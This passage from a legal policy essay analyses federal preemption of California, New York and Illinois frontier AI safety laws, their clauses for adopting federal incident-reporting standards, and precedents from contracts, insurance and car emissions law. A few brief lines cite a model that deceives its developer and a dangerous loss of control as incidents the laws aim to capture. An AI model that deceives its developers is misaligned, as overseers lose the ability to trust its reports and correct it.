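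The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser must adopt rules for it before then, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. xAI has 28 days after he adopts the final rules to ask for an injunction, so its deadline could fall after the law takes effect. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still pending in October.

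xAI has done worse in Minnesota, where it is challenging a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people. The Justice Department supported the company there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and the company appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech arguments in that case, so it will not test the commerce argument either.

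### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption worry most about the cost of following many laws at once. Nobody seems to have published measurements of what it costs to comply with the three frontier laws. Latham & Watkins predicted that Illinois's law, the third, would require modest adjustments, which suggests that it added fairly little apart from its audit requirement.

The cost of compliance could grow as more states pass laws. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first law costs a developer $5 million a year and each similar law after it adds $500,000. Three laws would cost $6 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. Fifty would cost $29.5 million, or 5.9% of that developer's revenue, but only about 0.15% for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. This example suggests that preemption would help the smaller covered developers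 most, and much more if many other states legislated.

The Justice Department says in its memo that a patchwork of state laws is particularly hard on start-ups. The argument is weaker against the frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It applies better to laws like Colorado's, because a small company may use AI to screen job applicants in several states.

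Conflicting duties would be worse than extra ones. Suppose one state required every frontier model to report users' plans for violence to the police, while another forbade any model to pass on a private conversation. A developer could try to apply each state's rule to the users there, but it might not know where a user was, and a single conversation could include people in both states. The current frontier laws contain no conflict this direct. Congress could wait for an actual conflict and override only the laws involved, but companies would face that conflict until Congress acted.

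AI risks also cross state lines. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could endanger people far from the developer's state. The federal government has access to classified information about such weapons that Illinois's emergency management agency lacks, so it is better placed to test whether models can help make them.

Federal expertise is a strong reason for federal regulation but a weak reason for preemption. If federal law set only minimum requirements, federal experts could test every model while states kept their own rules. Preemption is necessary only if state rules interfere with federal regulation, duplicate too much work, or let one state make choices in which the whole country should have a say. The last concern is most persuasive for a rule such as a kill switch requirement, which no state can apply only to itself.

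### The case for leaving states free

The simplest objection to preemption is that Congress may remove state protections without replacing them. This was a decisive weakness of the 2025 moratorium, and Congress could repeat it by accident in a better bill. Suppose Congress overrode the state frontier laws on July 1, 2027, but gave federal regulators 18 months to write the replacement. For all of 2028, developers would not be legally required to report a dangerous loss of control to the state or federal government, and Illinois's first audits would not happen. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule took effect.

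State experiments are also useful to Congress. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, the drafters of the June 2026 bill would have had no working state laws to borrow from.

Justice Brandeis gave the classic defence of state policy experiments in a 1932 dissent, six years before he wrote *Erie*. He said a state could serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition does not quite hold for frontier AI. If developers follow California's rule everywhere, the rule also affects people in Ohio, and nobody can compare the two states to see whether it worked. States can still learn which reporting forms officials find useful or whether auditors catch broken promises, so Brandeis's argument supports experiments with procedures better than experiments with rules about how to build a model.

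Congress is also slow to revise its laws, while AI changes quickly. New York, by contrast, rewrote the RAISE Act within about three months of the governor's signature. A federal definition based on computing power could stay in force for years after developers find ways to build dangerous models with less of it.

The June draft's three-year limit was a sensible response to this problem, since states could have acted again if Congress did nothing. But it would have made planning harder for developers. A preempted state law normally stays on the books, so California, New York and Illinois could probably have resumed enforcing theirs when the three years ended. Developers would have had to prepare for that in case Congress did not extend the preemption.

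Congress could instead let the Commerce Department update the details, which would be faster than passing a new statute. The rules would then depend heavily on whoever ran the department. If its officials stopped enforcing them, a state whose own law had been preempted could do little, unless Congress let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, as the June draft would have done.

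## Statutory clauses that tie state law to a federal standard

Congress can impose a federal standard by overriding state AI laws, but states can also agree to accept one. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each have a clause that lets developers follow certain federal rules instead of the state's own. On other subjects, Congress has left states a choice but narrowed their options or given them a reason to agree.

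### California's equivalence clause

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy a state duty by meeting a designated federal standard. California's is in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer may then declare to the office that it will comply by meeting the federal standard.

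A developer that has made that declaration violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The clause can therefore make voluntary federal advice binding. Suppose the Commerce Department publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours. No federal official could fine Tallis, the imaginary San Francisco developer, for ignoring the guidance. But if California had designated the guidance and Tallis had promised to follow it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

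The clause covers only incident reporting. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Tallis would still have to publish and follow its safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the law authorises a "compliance pathway" for incident reports, and he encouraged legislators to align the law with federal standards if Congress adopted any, while keeping California's "high bar". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, praised the law but said that federal standards "remain essential", according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

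California does not appear to have designated a federal alternative. In May 2026 the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, listed none. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027.

There are also few federal rules to designate. The closest federal statute may be the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which directs a federal agency to require companies in sectors such as energy and communications to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. That act deals with cybersecurity, so it could miss a model that deceives its developer without breaking into anything, and a rule with that gap is hardly equivalent to California's.

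Few developers may file a declaration, even if the federal standard is good. Suppose California designates a binding federal rule with a 72-hour deadline. Tallis has to obey that rule anyway, so a declaration only saves it from sending California a second report. But it gives up California's 15-day deadline, because a federal report on day five would now break state law too. If Tallis sees a 5% chance each year of reporting between the two deadlines, and expects a $1 million penalty when it does, the declaration costs it an average of $50,000 a year. Sending California a copy of the federal report would cost far less. The clause would be more useful if the federal form required different facts from California's, because a declaration would then save Tallis from preparing two reports on the same event.

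### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's clause is nearly identical to California's, but the New York State Senate's text requires a developer that uses it to send the state a copy of every incident report at the same time it sends the report to the federal government. New York's version saves developers less work but fixes a weakness in California's. If every developer in California switched to a federal standard, the Office of Emergency Services might receive no incident reports from them. Its annual public report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the report could be empty after a year with several serious incidents.

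The Illinois General Assembly's text goes much further, treating compliance with a designated federal standard as compliance with the whole act. But it also sets a higher bar for the federal standard, which must also require large developers to undergo independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own.

A federal standard could therefore qualify in one, two or all three states. In the table, the standard is assumed to match the state laws in every other respect.

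| Federal standard | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports within 15 days, no audits | Qualifies | Probably does not | Does not |
| Reports within 72 hours, no audits | Qualifies | Qualifies | Does not |
| Reports within 72 hours, with yearly independent audits | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

Officials in California and New York may refuse to designate a standard that qualifies. Illinois's agency "shall designate" at least one, even though no qualifying standard currently exists.

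The Illinois clause also leaves unclear which duties a developer satisfies by meeting the federal standard. It says a developer complies with the act "to the extent" that it meets that standard. Tallis could argue that meeting the standard excuses it from every duty in the act, including the whistleblower rules, even if the federal standard has no such rules. The attorney general could answer that meeting a standard on reports and audits does not show compliance with a duty the standard does not mention. The attorney general's reading is better, but legislators could have avoided the argument by listing the duties the clause covers. The state and federal audits may not match either, because the Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed the rules on frameworks and publication, while the federal audit must cover risk assessments and incident reports.

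### Whether the clauses avoid the problems of *Swift*

The clauses resemble Justice Tilghman's approach in Pennsylvania in 1822, when he said he would follow the U.S. Supreme Court on commercial law unless well satisfied that it was wrong. A state agency can likewise accept a federal standard unless it is weaker than the state's. Nobody outside California can make its officials accept one, just as nobody outside New York could make its courts give up *Stalker*. But California's legislature has already approved the idea of following a federal rule, while New York's judges in 1843 had no such instruction.

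A state also benefits from accepting a federal standard even if no other state does, because its developers no longer have to meet two sets of reporting rules. That makes the decision easier than it was for Inland, the imaginary state that would adopt the federal commercial rule only after its trading partners had.

A designated federal law could also have a single court to interpret it for every state, which the Negotiable Instruments Law lacked. In *Standard Oil v. Johnson* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a California decision about a state fuel tax because the decision depended on whether Army shops were part of the federal government. The Court could probably correct a California court that misread a designated federal AI statute. Its power to do so is less clear if the state has designated a guidance document, which may not be law.

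### Letting states replace a federal rule

Congress has tried several ways of giving states a choice without leaving them completely free.

| | Electronic contracts (2000) | Insurance agents (1999) | Car emissions (1967 and 1977) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A state enacts the uniform act | Too few states agree within three years | California obtains a federal waiver, and other states copy its standard |
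| Who decides | The state's legislature, then the courts | An association of state insurance regulators | Federal environmental officials |
| A state that does nothing | Gets the federal rule | Keeps its own rule, but agents may be able to bypass it through a national body | Gets the federal standard |

The E-SIGN Act of 2000 gives electronic contracts and signatures the same basic protection as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does. Section 102 allows a state to replace this federal rule by enacting the official 1999 text of the uniform act. A state can also replace it with a different law that is consistent with E-SIGN and does not favour a particular technology.

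For frontier AI, Congress could set a rule on incident reports and let any state replace it with an approved uniform act. North, the imaginary state with no AI law, would get the federal rule. East could replace that rule by enacting the uniform text, without waiting for other states to do the same. A state that disliked both texts could not keep its own, because its judges would have to apply the federal rule. That requirement would remove the main reason *Swift* failed.

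States may still alter the text. California enacted the Electronic Transactions Act in 1999 with many exceptions of its own. Lawyers then had to work out whether an altered version replaced the federal rule completely, partly or not at all. State courts also interpret their own state's version, so the law could diverge between two states with the same text, as it did between New York and other states over old debts.

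E-SIGN would also be a poor model for AI because it refers to the text that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 1999, so a state that adopts a later revision may not qualify. That matters little for a rule that signatures can be electronic, but a computing threshold could be out of date within a few years. Congress could accept later versions automatically, but then a body outside the federal government would decide when federal law gives way to state law. The Commission also has not written a frontier AI act for Congress to refer to.

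### Threatening states with a national body

In the 1990s an insurance agent who sold policies in thirty states needed thirty licences, often with different forms and requirements. In the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress threatened that unless a majority of states adopted uniform or reciprocal licensing laws within three years, it would create the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, whose members could work across state lines more easily. Under a reciprocal law, a state licenses an out-of-state agent who is in good standing in their home state, applies and pays the fee, without imposing further tests.

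Enough states adopted reciprocal laws by the 2002 deadline to prevent the creation of the national body. But California and Florida, two of the largest insurance markets, stayed out for years, partly because some other states did not check applicants' fingerprints.

The earlier model of states choosing a commercial rule helps explain both results. Centre would gain $3 million a year from uniformity if the other states switched, but dropping its own rule would cost it $4 million. If a national body would cost Centre another $2 million a year, it should switch to prevent one. But if the other states can form a majority without Centre, it can keep its rule and still avoid a national body. A majority test therefore puts the least pressure on a large state when the smaller ones are already willing to agree.

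The act also let the National Association of Insurance Commissioners decide whether states had done enough, though its members were the state regulators who stood to lose power. A federal court could review the decision, but a neutral official would have been a better choice. The threat may not have been very strong either. Congress created the national body anyway in 2015, but the president had to appoint its board, and for years the board had no members.

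Congress could give states with frontier AI laws until 2029 to accept one another's incident reports and audits. If they failed, developers could file everything with one federal office instead. Congress could require every state with a frontier law to take part. A majority of all fifty states would be a poor test, because only three have such laws. A majority of those three would also be a poor test, because New York and Illinois could satisfy it while California, where most major developers are, refused. Congress would also have to list the reports and audits covered, or states could disagree about whether they had met the condition.

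States can also write triggers into their own laws. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes laws in Connecticut and Maine that required labels on genetically modified food but would take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws. Vermont's law had no such condition. Less than a month after it took effect, Congress barred state labelling rules and substituted a much weaker federal standard.

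This kind of trigger protects a state from the disadvantages of acting alone. Ohio could pass a frontier AI law that takes effect once five other states have one. But if six states pass such laws and each requires the other five to be in effect first, none ever will be. To avoid this, each law would have to count the others once they are passed, even if they are not yet in effect.

### Two standards for cars

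California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that carmakers began asking for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania considered rules of their own. By 1967 the industry had learned that it could tolerate two standards, but not more. That year Congress overrode state emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver.

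Under this arrangement, now in Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, federal officials must grant California a waiver unless they find one of a few specific faults, such as that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with plans to clean up polluted air adopt standards identical to California's, but not standards that differ from both California's and the federal ones.

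The arrangement allows one large state to experiment and others to follow it, while protecting manufacturers from fifty different rules. But every state using the stricter standard depends on California keeping its waiver. The first Trump administration withdrew part of an earlier waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions in which Congress cancelled three waivers. One of them covered California's requirement that all new cars sold there by 2035 be electric, hydrogen or plug-in hybrid. About a dozen states that had copied the requirement lost federal permission for it when California did.

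California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the Congressional Review Act, the shortcut Congress had used, applies to federal agency rules and not to waivers. The resolutions left sections 209 and 177 unchanged, so the two-standard system remains in the statute and California can still apply for waivers. But the strictest recent standards no longer have the waivers they need, and the Act forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it.

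A version for frontier AI would let each state choose between a federal standard and California's. New York could not have its own reporting deadline, and Illinois could not have been the first state to require yearly audits. States would lose some useful experiments, but there would never be more than two rules to reconcile. They would also have to agree that California should write the second one. California's smog was partly a local problem, whereas a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is no more dangerous to Californians than to anyone else.

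Having two standards also makes less sense for AI models than for cars. A carmaker can sell different cars in Ohio and California, but an AI developer usually offers the same model in both states, so Ohio's choice of the federal standard might make little difference within the state.

The two-standard system works well when states refuse to agree, since no state can enforce a third standard, but less well when it is unclear which rules count as part of a standard. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a rule restricting which vehicles fleet operators buy could count as an emission standard. For AI, courts would face similar questions about whether a rule on audits or whistleblowers was part of the safety standard.

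### Accepting another state's reports and audits

The existing equivalence clauses refer only to federal standards, so California cannot designate New York's reporting rule, even though New York's deadline is stricter. If California's legislators added state laws to the state's clause, Tallis could prepare one report under New York's rule and send California a copy, without any action by Congress.

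Audits would be more complicated. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires them of frontier developers, but California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the one that requires a state agency to set criteria for expert organisations that assess AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire these organisations.

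SB 813 directs the agency, where practicable, to accept reports and audits already prepared for similar requirements. This applies only to the section on how organisations qualify for state designation, so it does not commit California to mutual acceptance of audits, such as accepting an Illinois audit of Tallis.

The other law could make it harder for states to accept each other's audits. From 2029, only auditors on a California registry may conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Both laws define these audits as assessments of controls needed to comply with state law, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. If "state law" means California law, Tallis's Illinois auditor would not need to register. But if California later required its own audits and wanted to accept the Illinois one, the auditor might have to register first.

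The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the two laws could add to regulatory fragmentation, while OpenAI supported both. The objection is premature as long as California does not require frontier developers to undergo audits. It would be much stronger if ten states each had a registry, because an auditor might then have to pay ten fees and follow ten sets of independence rules. States could solve this by accepting registration in any state whose rules were as strict as their own.

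If every state accepted every other state's audits unconditionally, forum shopping would return. Tallis could have its audit done under the easiest state's rules, much as Brown and Yellow reincorporated in Tennessee to get into federal court. The insurance laws limited forum shopping by relying on the agent's home-state licence. AI laws could instead accept another state's audit only if it met the receiving state's minimum requirements, and let officials ask for whatever was missing.

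### Weak federal standards and withdrawn guidance

Critics of equivalence clauses might worry that state officials would designate a weak federal standard to please developers or the White House. The requirement of substantial equivalence gives some protection. California and New York also have to designate the standard by regulation, which normally gives the public a chance to comment, and opponents could challenge the regulation in court. Illinois's agency only has to post its choice on a website, and a bad choice there could do more harm because complying with the designated standard counts towards compliance with the whole act.

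A larger problem is that the clauses compare what the rules require, but not how well anyone enforces them. A federal office could copy California's reporting rule word for word and never read the reports. The rule would still qualify, and California might not receive the reports. The other two states should adopt New York's simple remedy, a requirement to send copies.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that federal standards may also become outdated. This is a serious objection to preemption but a weaker one to an equivalence clause, because California can tighten its own reporting rule at any time. If the federal standard is then no longer equivalent, the Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation.

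A more immediate danger is that the federal government will withdraw the standard. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that led the government to seek safety test results from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A future president could drop the SI Force's audit deadline just as quickly.

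California's law requires the office to revoke a designation when the federal document no longer meets the conditions, and the state's own rule then applies again. But the office may take months to act, and until it does, the law lets a developer rely on the designated document. Suppose federal guidance disappears on March 1, 2027, Tallis discovers its forged logs on April 13, and the office revokes the designation on June 1. In April, Tallis might claim to comply by sending its report to a federal office that had already closed.

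Illinois's clause is even less clear. A developer can rely on a federal standard until the developer withdraws its declaration, and the law requires the agency only to post updated guidance on its website. A court might well decide that a cancelled designation no longer protects anyone, but legislators in all three states could remove the doubt by providing that the state's own deadline returns automatically on the day the federal standard ends, becomes too weak to qualify, or no longer has an office to receive reports.
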